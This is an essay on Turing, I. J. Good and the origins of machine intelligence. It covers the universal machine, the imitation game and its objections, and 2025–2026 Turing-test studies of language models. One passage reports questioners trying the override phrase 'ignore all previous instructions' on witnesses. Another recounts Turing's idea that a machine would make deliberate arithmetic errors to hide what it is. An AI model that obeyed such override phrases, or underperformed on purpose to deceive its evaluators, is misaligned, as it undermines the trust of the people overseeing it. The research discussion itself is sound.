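# Turing, I. J. Good and the Origins of Machine Intelligence

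## Who Turing and Good were, and the machines they knew

Machine intelligence is the older British name for the field called "artificial intelligence" since 1955. Alan Turing (1912–1954) and I. J. Good (1916–2009), British mathematicians who had broken German ciphers together during the Second World War, wrote some of its founding texts between 1947 and 1970. Turing proposed judging whether a machine thinks by its answers to typed questions, and suggested building a simple machine and then teaching it as one teaches a child. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. He expected such a machine to design still better ones, in a runaway process he called an "intelligence explosion". Both men based their reasoning on the general-purpose electronic computer, which Turing had conceived on paper in 1936 and which first ran in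 1948.

### Two codebreakers

Turing was a logician at King's College, Cambridge, where he wrote *On Computable Numbers* (1936), which describes the universal machine. He then spent two years at Princeton. On 4 September 1939, the day after Britain declared war, he reported to Bletchley Park, the government's codebreaking centre. There he designed the Bombe, which searched for the settings of the German Enigma cipher machine, and headed Hut 8, the section that attacked the German navy's Enigma messages. He joined the National Physical Laboratory near London in 1945 to design a computer. In 1948, fed up with the delays there, he moved to the University of Manchester as deputy director of Max Newman's Computing Machine Laboratory. He died in June 1954, aged 41.

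Good, a Londoner and the son of a watchmaker from Russian-ruled Poland, took a Cambridge doctorate in pure mathematics and won the Cambridgeshire chess championship in 1939. In Banks's *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996), he recalled reaching Bletchley Park on 27 May 1941, the day the battleship *Bismarck* sank. He worked under Turing in Hut 8, and from September 1943 in the "Newmanry", Newman's section, which used machines against the German army's Lorenz teleprinter cipher. Newman then took him to Manchester as a lecturer. From 1948 Good spent eleven years at GCHQ, the peacetime successor to Bletchley Park, and after shorter posts in England and America he settled in Virginia in 1967. By then he was a leading statistician of the Bayesian school, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, attributes Good's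 move into statistics to what he learned from Turing in Hut 8.

Turing and Good did not work together at Manchester. According to Good, Newman hired Turing after Good had left, and when Good wanted to boast, he said the department had needed two mathematicians to replace him.

### One machine for every task

A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an endless tape divided into squares, a scanner that examines one square at a time, and a table of instructions. The scanner can print a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its "state", which one can picture as the position of a dial. In *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, Copeland and Proudfoot give a small example of Turing's own, which has four states and starts in state a on a blank tape.

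| State | Square scanned | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank | prints 0, moves right | b |
| b | blank | moves right | c |
| c | blank | prints 1, moves right | d |
| d | blank | moves right | a |

Following the table by hand fills the tape with 0, a gap, 1 and a gap, repeated without end. This machine can do nothing else. Printing only 1s would take a different table, which to an engineer of 1936 meant a different machine.

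Turing's universal machine removes the need for a second device. It also has a fixed table, but a longer one that contains only the instructions for following other tables. Someone writes the four lines above on its tape in code. The universal machine finds the line that matches the current state and symbol, carries it out, records the next state and repeats the process, printing alternating 0s and 1s. If someone changes the code for the first line so that it prints a 1, the same machine prints only 1s, without being rebuilt.

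The universal machine can work out, from a suitable tape, whatever a clerk could work out by following rules by rote, given enough paper and time. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann said in a 1948 lecture that one would expect this to be impossible, since the machine has to match others twice its size and complexity. Turing had explained in 1947 that the extra complexity goes into the tape. In the same 1936 paper, he also showed that there are some tasks no machine of this kind can do, a limit later used by critics of the idea that machines can think.

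### From Colossus to the stored program

The machines Turing and Good worked with during the war were built for specific tasks. The Bombe only searched the wheel positions of the Enigma. Colossus, which the Post Office engineer Thomas Flowers and his team built in 1943 for Newman's attack on the Lorenz cipher, was more flexible because its next step could depend on an intermediate result. But it did not store instructions in memory, and its operators set it up for each new job with plugs and switches.

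Colossus showed that a machine with thousands of electronic valves could be reliable enough to use, which left design and money as the remaining obstacles to a large electronic computer. It contained about 2,400 valves. These are switches whose only moving part is a beam of electrons, so they were far faster than the relays in most Bombes. Most engineers thought that a machine with so many valves would always have one broken, and Good told Banks that he had doubted its reliability too. Flowers knew that valves last much longer if they are left on. Good once calculated that the machine could sometimes get through 10<sup>11</sup> binary operations before it went noticeably wrong.

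At the end of 1945, Turing produced *Proposed Electronic Calculator*, a 48-page design for the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE, with circuit diagrams, sample programs and a cost estimate. The ACE would store its instructions as numbers in the same memory as its data, so changing those numbers would give it a different job. This design is called a stored-program computer, and nearly every computer since has worked this way.

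Historians dispute who deserves credit for the stored-program computer. Von Neumann had circulated a design for one some months before Turing's report. Turing advised his readers to study that design alongside his own, and he never mentioned the universal machine in the report. Copeland and Proudfoot, who take Turing's side throughout, cite draft fragments in which Turing did relate the ACE to the universal machine. They also cite a letter of November 1946 in which von Neumann credited him with the proof that a single mechanism can be universal. The letter is good evidence because it dates from the time and comes from the rival party. There is no real doubt that Turing himself thought he was building a universal machine, since in a lecture in February 1947 he called computers like the ACE "practical versions of the universal machine".

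Work on the ACE stalled, and Manchester had a machine running first. On 21 June 1948 a small machine known as the Baby ran a program of 17 instructions. In May 1947 Good had written out twelve basic operations for the engineer Tom Kilburn, such as "add the number in a given store to the running total" and "jump to a given instruction if the running total is not negative". The Baby used five of these, one of them in modified form, plus an order to stop. Copeland and Proudfoot traced the Baby's instructions to Good's list by comparing the two, and they add that Good's list was itself a simplification of one by von Neumann's group. Kilburn never acknowledged Good's contribution, and Good himself told Banks that he had done little for the project beyond some 90 pages of notes.

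General-purpose machines made it easier to investigate whether a machine could think. With special-purpose equipment, each idea about how thinking works would have needed its own apparatus and budget. On a stored-program computer, a chess player or a model of a nerve network is a list of numbers that one person can write, test and rewrite. Turing told the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby that the ACE could in theory model any other machine, and that he was more interested in using it to model the brain than in practical computing. Because the instructions are stored in memory as numbers, a program can also change them while it runs, and in his 1947 lecture Turing proposed this as the way a machine could learn from experience.

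This makes it easy to try writing instructions for thinking, but does not show that it can be done. The first machines also had very little memory. The cut-down ACE that ran in May 1950 had a few per cent of the memory Turing had asked for, and he tried out his chess rules with pencil and paper.

### The mechanisers Good looked back to

Good saw the computer as a late product of a long effort to devise tools that aid thought or partly replace it. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) begins with a list of people, most of them philosophers, who had devised such tools over two thousand years.

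- **Aristotle** reduced a part of argument to rules of form: if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, whatever the letters stand for.
- **Blaise Pascal** built a geared machine in the 1640s that added and subtracted.
- **Gottfried Leibniz** designed one that multiplied and divided as well.
- **Charles Babbage** designed engines to carry out long calculations without a human clerk, and finished none of them. His Analytical Engine, which would have taken its orders from punched cards, is the one that prompted Ada Lovelace's remark about originality. Good blamed the British Treasury for Babbage's failure.
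- **George Boole** turned logic into algebra in *The Laws of Thought* (1854), so that one could calculate whether a conclusion follows.

Good also put the theory of probability on the list, with Pascal and Leibniz among its founders. For a Bayesian, probability is the part of reasoning that deals with uncertain evidence. Good wrote that many scientists did not begin to suspect that robots were feasible until electronic computers arrived. He thought their suspicion was justified less by anything computers had yet done than by the speed and reliability with which electronics handles information. He had seen that speed and reliability in Colossus, but he could not say so in 1959.

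### The wartime conversations

Hut 8 was a good place to think about machines and chess. The Bombe worked by guided search, using a guessed scrap of German text to narrow the possible Enigma settings to a few candidates, which people then tried by hand on a copy of the cipher machine. Chess poses a similar problem, because there are far too many lines of play to examine and a player needs some rule for choosing which to follow. Bletchley Park also deliberately recruited chess players. Hugh Alexander, Turing's deputy in Hut 8 and later its head, had twice been British chess champion.

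Good told Banks that he and Turing discussed "the possibility of machine intelligence and automatic chess". Turing also taught him Go, and they kept playing after Turing left the hut. Muggleton, in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, who dated the start of Turing's ideas on chess machines to talks with Good in 1941. Donald Michie (1923–2007) later joined the discussions. He was Good's closest collaborator in the Newmanry and afterwards founded Britain's first artificial intelligence laboratory, at Edinburgh. According to Hodges, the discussions with Michie extended to the mechanisation of thought in general, probability, and a machine that could learn. Copeland and Proudfoot say that during the war Turing circulated a typescript on machine intelligence, now lost, which they call the earliest paper in the field.

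The witnesses spoke decades after the events, which limits how far their accounts can be relied on. Anyone who worked at Bletchley Park had to say, if asked, that they had been in the Foreign Office. Good first revealed what he had done in 1976, and the British and American governments released the full account of Colossus only in 2000. Copeland and Proudfoot cite Michie's interviews from 1995 and 1998 for both the 1941 date and the lost typescript. But according to the notice for the Computer Conservation Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2002), a seminar of pioneers' recollections, Michie became Turing's colleague in 1942, so he can only have repeated what others told him about 1941.

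Good gave Banks no year for the chess talk when he spoke to him in December 1993, half a century later, and his memory for dates could slip. He first dated his own move to the Newmanry to October 1943 and later to April, while Alexander's internal history of 1945 gives September, which Zabell rightly prefers. The conversations very likely took place, and it is plausible that they began in 1941, since Good worked under Turing from May of that year. Nobody now knows what was in the typescript.

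The written record starts in 1945 with the ACE report, in which Turing wrote that the machine could easily play a bad game of chess. He added that there were signs it could be made to "display intelligence at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes", and so to play very well. This remark in an engineering document is brief but settled, and it fits what Good and Michie remembered. In his first book, drafted in 1946, Good thanked Turing, Newman and Michie for reading it. Turing and Good exchanged letters between July and September 1948 about the number of neurons in the brain, machine intelligence and a chess-playing machine that Michie had described. Copies that belonged to Turing's mother survive in Cambridge.

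Their main writings on the subject, with the papers that prepared the ground, are these:

- **1936**: Turing, *On Computable Numbers*. The universal machine.
- **1945**: Turing, *Proposed Electronic Calculator*. The design of the ACE, with the remark on chess.
- **1947**: Turing, lecture on the ACE, London. The earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence.
- **1948**: Turing, *Intelligent Machinery*. A report to the National Physical Laboratory, unpublished in his lifetime.
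- **1950**: Turing, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The imitation game and the child machine.
- **1950**: Good, *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. His Bayesian theory of reasoning.
- **About 1951**: Turing, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. A talk.
- **1951**: Turing, *Can Digital Computers Think?* A radio broadcast.
- **1952**: Turing, Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?* A radio discussion.
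- **1953**: Turing, *Chess*. His rules for a chess-playing program.
- **1959**: Good, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. A lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958.
- **1962**: Good, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. A short essay in a collection he edited.
- **1965**: Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The intelligence explosion.
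- **1970**: Good, *Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers*. His later thoughts on the consequences.

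## The imitation game and what counts as thinking

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so he replaced it with a game whose results anyone could count. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) first considers defining "machine" and "think" as people ordinarily use the words, which Turing called absurd because it would settle the question by opinion poll. Ordinary definitions would also have fixed the answer in advance. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes a dictionary of the period that contrasts a machine with a being that has "life, consciousness and will", and one of Turing's first critics cited that entry against him.

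### The versions of the game

Between 1948 and 1952 he described the game in several forms. They differ enough that a machine could pass one and fail another.

| Version | Who takes part | What the judge does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1948 | A weak chess player as judge. In another room, a second weak player and an operator who works through a chess program on paper | Plays a game by relayed moves against one of them and guesses which | Turing gave no figure, but expected the guess to be quite difficult |
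| Man and woman, 1950 | A man (A), a woman (B) and a questioner | Sends typed questions to both and decides which is which | This game supplies the baseline: how often A deceives the questioner |
| Machine and woman, 1950 | A machine in A's place, a woman and a questioner | The same | The questioner is wrong as often as in the man–woman game |
| Machine and man, 1950 | A computer with enough memory, enough speed and a suitable program, a man as B, and a questioner | The same, with a machine to pick out | The computer plays A's part "satisfactorily" |
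| Jury, 1952 | A jury with no expertise in machines, and one hidden witness at a time, who is sometimes a man | Sends typed questions and decides whether the witness is a man or a machine | The machine deceives a considerable proportion of the jury |

The report *Intelligent Machinery* ends with the chess version of the game, and Turing added that he had tried something like it himself. He already thought that learning a language would be more impressive than playing chess, but feared that it depended too much on sense organs and movement. Gonçalves traces the change from chess to conversation to a Manchester seminar in October 1949, where the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that a machine can play chess only because someone can write down the rules, and that nobody can write down the rules of good conversation.

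Some commentators have read the opening of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to mean that the machine must pass for a woman. Jack Copeland, introducing the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks this unlikely, because a later passage gives B's part to a man and in the 1952 broadcast the machine has to "pretend to be a man". The man–woman game still sets the standard for the machine. Suppose men deceive the questioner in 30 games out of 100. A machine that also manages 30 has done as well as a man pretending to be a woman, so it need not reach 50.

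The 70 per cent figure that people usually call the pass mark comes from elsewhere in the paper, where Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular individuals, points out that this is a prediction and not part of the criterion. It would be a generous pass mark, because a machine could meet it even if 70 per cent of questioners identified it correctly, whereas random guessing would be right only half the time.

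Turing wanted the questions to range over almost any subject. His sample questions include a chess problem, the sum 34957 + 70764, and a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines. The witness takes about thirty seconds to do the sum and answers 105621, which is too low by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the error there, but he says later that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

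### What Turing meant the game to do

In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy wrote of "the Turing definition of thinking". Many later writers have also treated the imitation game as a definition, but Copeland finds no support for this in Turing's text. Turing called the game a "criterion", and in 1952 he said that he was not trying to define thinking.

Turing also raised an objection that would defeat any such definition. A machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very unlike what a person does, and so fail the game. He called the objection very strong, and replied only that it need not worry anyone if a machine does play well. This reply makes sense if passing the game is enough to show that a machine thinks and failing doesn't rule it out. Copeland compares passing to breathing unaided, which shows that someone is alive, although a person on a ventilator may be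 alive too.

Gonçalves reads the game as a thought experiment. On his account, Turing used a method described by the physicist Ernst Mach, which varies a case in small steps to see whether the original conclusion still holds. Mach imagined a stone dropped from greater and greater heights, until it is as far away as the moon, and one would not expect it to stop being drawn to the earth at any point. Turing varied the players, from man and woman to machine and woman, machine and man, and even one machine imitating another. He asked why the experiment should not be tried at once with existing computers, and answered that his question was whether there are "imaginable computers which would do well".

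This reading explains why Turing never said how many questioners to use or what margin would be decisive. It fits less well with his remark that the only really satisfactory support for his forecasts would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment. Gonçalves takes that remark as rhetoric, but Turing also specified a session length and an average questioner, so he seems to have at least considered a real trial.

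The logician Robin Gandy, Turing's student and friend, remembered the paper as "propaganda". According to Gandy, Turing wanted philosophers and scientists to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently. He wrote the paper quickly and read parts of it aloud with a smile, "sometimes with a giggle". Gandy published this more than forty years after Turing's death, but his account is supported by the paper itself, where Turing describes some of his arguments as "recitations tending to produce belief". Gandy's reading is compatible with Copeland's. Turing offered a serious criterion, a sufficient sign of thinking, in a paper he wrote to persuade.

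### A machine that looks everything up

A questioner can type only so many characters in five minutes, so the number of possible five-minute conversations is finite. In principle, someone could write a table that gives a good reply for every point in every one of them. A machine with this table could look up the conversation so far and print the listed reply. It would pass the test, but hardly anyone would say that it thinks. Shannon and McCarthy published this objection to the test in 1956, though philosophers usually credit it to Ned Block, whose version appeared in 1981.

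The table would be too large to build. Four questions of fifty characters each, typed with 26 letters and a space, allow 27<sup>200</sup> possibilities, or about 10<sup>286</sup>, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Leaving out gibberish would shorten the table enormously, but not enough, and a questioner could type gibberish anyway.

Copeland therefore answers that the objection shows an unthinking machine could pass in some possible world, where such tables exist and a machine can search them in time. In his view, Turing needed to claim only that anything that plays the game well in the actual world thinks. In the 1952 broadcast, Max Newman remarked that the Manchester computer could play perfect chess by analysing every variation, if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years. Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty was in the time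 factor.

That keeps the test usable in practice. But if the table does not think, then, as Block argued, thinking depends on how a machine arrives at its answers, and the answers are only evidence of how it did so.

Turing had come close to the same idea in his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, from about 1951. He granted that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests, but said this would hardly be adequate proof. Its failure would show when it kept repeating the same sort of mistake and could neither correct itself nor be corrected by argument.

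The remark fails against Block's ideal table, which also holds a graceful reply to every correction for as long as the test lasts. It works well against any table that someone could really build, because such a table would have gaps and the machine would fail in the same way each time it met the same one. Gonçalves reports that in the same talk Turing called it cheating to arrange a machine's experience so that the machine grew into a form its makers had already intended, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". The lookup table is an extreme case of this, since all its wit comes from the people who filled it in.

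The programs that now pass Turing's test are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. One of them, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, consists of 405 billion stored numbers. That is far too few to hold the table of conversations that Block's machine uses, so the model must produce its replies in a different way.

### Small talk and the early contests

A machine can pass much more easily when the questioner is undemanding. Someone who asks only how the witness's day is going gives the machine few chances to repeat a mistake and never finds out whether it can take correction.

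Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1966 program that matched keywords and turned the user's own phrases into questions, showed how little some people need to see before they attribute understanding to a machine. Weizenbaum called his experiment a "striking form of Turing's test". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) traces the idea of the test as a practical contest to this remark and to the Loebner Prize, an annual competition that began in the early 1990s. The organisers gave smaller awards each year but never awarded the grand prize for a robust pass, and they stopped the competition in 2020, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023).

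In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London, where a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test, because a third of the judges is more than the 30 per cent implied by Turing's forecast. The program posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to overlook its flawed English and gaps in its knowledge.

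These trials became much larger with language models. *Who are you?* describes a 2023 online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model and then guessed which it was. They were right in 68 per cent of all games and in 60 per cent of those against a machine. Like the 1952 jury version, the game has one witness at a time. This makes it easier for the machine than the three-player game, where the questioner can compare its answers with a person's.

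### The three-player game since 2025

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the harder version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They first released the study in 2025, and the published version adds a longer test. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as questioner and four as the human witness. The questioner typed messages of up to 300 characters to the human and the machine at once on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the questioner said which was human. The machine's replies came after a short delay that depended on their length. A typical game contained eight messages.

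The models received one of two prompts, or written instructions. The plain prompt stated that the model was taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the questioner that it was human, and it included the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The table gives the share of games in which the questioner took the machine for the human.

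| Witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if questioners did no better than chance against it, and both models with the persona prompt met that standard in both groups. Questioners might also do no better than chance if they weren't paying attention, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check. The questioners identified it as the machine in 77 per cent of games, so they could tell a poor enough machine from a person. Some of those it fooled thought it was human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

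If Turing's forecast were used as a pass mark, a machine would have to deceive the questioner in at least 30 per cent of games. GPT-4.5 and LLaMA would have passed overall with the plain prompt alone, and ELIZA, with 27 per cent among the Prolific workers, would have missed by three points. These results are a good reason not to use the forecast this way.

GPT-4.5's 73 per cent means that questioners picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual person. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that questioners rely on their own ideas of how people and machines behave. A program can fit those ideas better than a stranger who is being themselves. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

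Questioners made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, the sort of questioning Turing had in mind, in only 12 per cent. They were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though few did so.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and a fixed fifteen minutes, which brought the typical conversation to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Questioners took GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMA in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. The extra time helped questioners identify ELIZA but made no evident difference with the newer models.

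Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the game in Finland, expecting a model to do worse in a language with less training text and a wide gap between formal and everyday speech. The model, ChatGPT 5.2, wrote its own prompt from the description of the experiment given to the human players. The 36 games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, and in their final verdicts 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The study found no sign that using Finnish helped the judges, but with so few games it could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the machine, and it had no weak program like ELIZA as a check. Judges who went by language, above all by colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right, while those who probed for the known weaknesses of language models did better.

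The written conversations still contain differences between humans and machines that people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original questioners had judged 55 per cent of these pairs correctly, while GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, judged 89 per cent correctly. The persona prompt cut human accuracy from 69 to 40 per cent and misled the language models used as judges, but it did not affect GPTZero. However, GPTZero was little better than chance at recognising ELIZA, which suggests that it detects the statistical patterns of language models rather than machine authorship in general.

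Speech was harder for machines to imitate, at least in early 2026. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classed about 84 per cent of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. Turing had excluded the voice from his game so that tone would not help the questioner.

### What a pass shows

If passing the game defined thinking, GPT-4.5 would be thinking when its prompt described a shy teenager who uses slang but not without that description, a result that nobody who called the game a definition can have wanted.

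How strongly a pass suggests thinking depends on the quality of the questioning. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, in which the examiner follows up each answer to find out whether the candidate understands the subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Eight messages of small talk are a poor examination. The fifteen-minute games are better evidence that a model can keep up a conversation, but more time for chat does not make the game an examination. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game now measures likeness to a human, of which intelligence is one part.

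They also argue that tricks of style alone cannot explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in half the games. This holds only if questioners attend to the right things. The Finnish judges who trusted colloquial language did worse than chance, so a trick of style may be enough to fool judges like them.

Gonçalves argues that none of these trials is Turing's test, because Turing wanted the machine to pick up human fallibility during its education, without special "coaching", and a persona prompt is coaching. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions, and that a developer could train the persona into the model instead. The 1950 paper supports both sides, because it also describes a machine programmed to make deliberate mistakes in the game. Even if the game is read as a thought experiment, the trials bear on Turing's question of whether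 there are imaginable computers that would do well, because some real computers do.

If Turing's paper was propaganda, it should be judged by its other forecast, that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". In everyday use this has largely come true, though late. Companies now sell models with a setting for how much "reasoning" they should do, and few customers object to the word. People who study the question still dispute whether machines think. Jones and Bergen cite a count of more than 800 separate claims and counterarguments about whether a machine could pass Turing's test and what it would mean if one did.

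## Three objections to machine thought: originality, Gödel's theorem and consciousness

Turing devoted about twelve of the 28 pages of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to nine objections to machine thought. The three that have lasted longest are that a machine originates nothing, that mathematical logic sets limits to machines, and that a machine feels nothing. The other six were that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate, that there is some particular thing, such as enjoying strawberries and cream, that no machine will ever do, that the nervous system varies continuously while a digital computer moves in steps, that no set of rules covers everything people do, and that people may have telepathy, an argument he called "quite a strong one".

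### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on Babbage's planned Analytical Engine. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything", and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Later critics turned her remark into a general argument:

1. A computer does only what its program orders.
2. Whatever comes out of a program is the work of the person who wrote it.
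3. Therefore a computer never originates anything.

Turing thought Lovelace's view was reasonable given the evidence she had. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital computer that could originate something. He agreed that a computer follows its program but did not accept that its results therefore belong to the programmer.

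Turing's quickest reply to the originality objection was that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out what to expect hurriedly and carelessly. He thought that people who deny machines can surprise us assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. But someone who knows the rules of chess still has to work hard to find the best move.

However, a machine can surprise people by being unpredictable without producing anything they would call original. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from its earlier ones. He mentioned the program in answer to a different objection.

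Turing's reply from learning is better. A programmer writes the rules by which a learning machine changes its behaviour, but the resulting behaviour also depends on what the machine is taught. Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside the machine. He also asked who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". Having been taught therefore can't rule out originality in a machine unless it also rules it out in people.

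### Good on proofs and judgements

In the years after Turing's paper, speakers at computing conferences often said that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, "except when it goes wrong". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good granted that this had helped explain the early machines to newcomers. He thought it was becoming less convincing now that programs could play draughts and prove elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have thought of.

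Good's example was the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. Call the triangle AOB, with OA equal to OB. A common school proof draws an extra line from O to the base and compares the two halves. The machine's proof needs no extra line, because it compares the triangle with its own mirror image, BOA:

- OA in the triangle equals OB in the mirror image.
- OB in the triangle equals OA in the mirror image.
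- The angle at O is the same in both.

Two triangles that match in two sides and the angle between them are congruent, so the angle at A equals the angle at B. Pappus of Alexandria had used this proof some 1,600 years earlier, but a program can evidently produce a proof that its programmer did not have in mind. Good claimed only this much, and he conceded that programs had so far produced little really original thought.

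He also wrote that people would tend to say a machine had made a "judgement" when its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected such judgements from machines that learn by reinforcement, that is, from signals of reward and punishment.

This usefully describes how people talk, and it fits today's language models, whose answers even their makers cannot fully explain. But it would be an odd definition, because a decision would stop being a judgement once somebody worked out the logic behind it, and a fault that nobody could trace would count as a judgement.

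### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of Lovelace's objection, because a proof is either valid or not and specialists usually know whether a theorem is new. Until recently the evidence was modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and revises programs, on 67 problems in 2025. It improved slightly on the best known result in 23, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said that an expert in the right area might have got any one of these results within months.

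An Anthropic employee then asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's language model, to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published in August, Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised this to 67.2 per cent, a result the employee had not asked for.

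In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This was the second of the seven Millennium Prize problems to be solved. The proof is an awkward example for the question of originality because rumours had circulated among mathematicians about where it came from. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

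On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself that he had made with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's standard library.

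Alpöge guided the work for months. He was thinking of an older proof of a similar theorem in a simpler setting. That proof depends on a function being zero several times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. He and Claude found a construction that could replace one such repetition. Claude then suggested chaining together about √X copies of it for a sum over the primes up to X, an idea that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. By his account, Claude far outpaced him near the end.

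Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, and Claude had learned from centuries of human mathematics, so someone who sides with Lovelace can argue that Claude originated nothing. But a doctoral student also works on a supervisor's problem with other people's methods, and nobody concludes that the student originates nothing. Close guidance isn't always necessary either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's contrast between this work and the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The claim that machines never originate anything is now false by any standard that counts human mathematicians as original.

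Good's word "judgement" suits the √X suggestion well, since nobody can say exactly how Claude arrived at it. Every step of the proof's logic, by contrast, can be inspected, but the proof is too long for anyone to have understood yet. Alpöge's attempts to write it out for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages.

### Gödel's theorem and Turing's replies

The objection from logic starts with a theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system has a finite alphabet, a finite set of axioms and a finite set of rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. A computer can apply the rules repeatedly and print each theorem in turn. Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent and strong enough for simple arithmetic, there is a true statement of arithmetic that the system cannot prove.

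In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas considers a formula, usually called G, which amounts to "This formula is unprovable-in-the-system". If the system proved G, then G would be false, but a consistent system of this kind proves nothing false. So G cannot be proved in the system. That is what G means, so G is true.

To know that G is true, someone who follows this argument must also know that the system is consistent. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

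Turing obtained a similar result for machines in 1936. In his 1950 paper, he illustrated it with a question for a computer: will the machine with the following description ever answer "yes" to any question? For a suitably chosen description, the computer must either answer wrongly or never answer. Critics took this as a limitation that people do not share.

Turing had already replied to the objection from Gödel's theorem in his 1947 lecture. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", he said, but the theorems do not limit how much intelligence a machine may show if it is not expected to be infallible. In 1950 he pointed out that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He also argued that a person who finds a question one machine cannot answer has beaten only that machine, and another machine might answer it.

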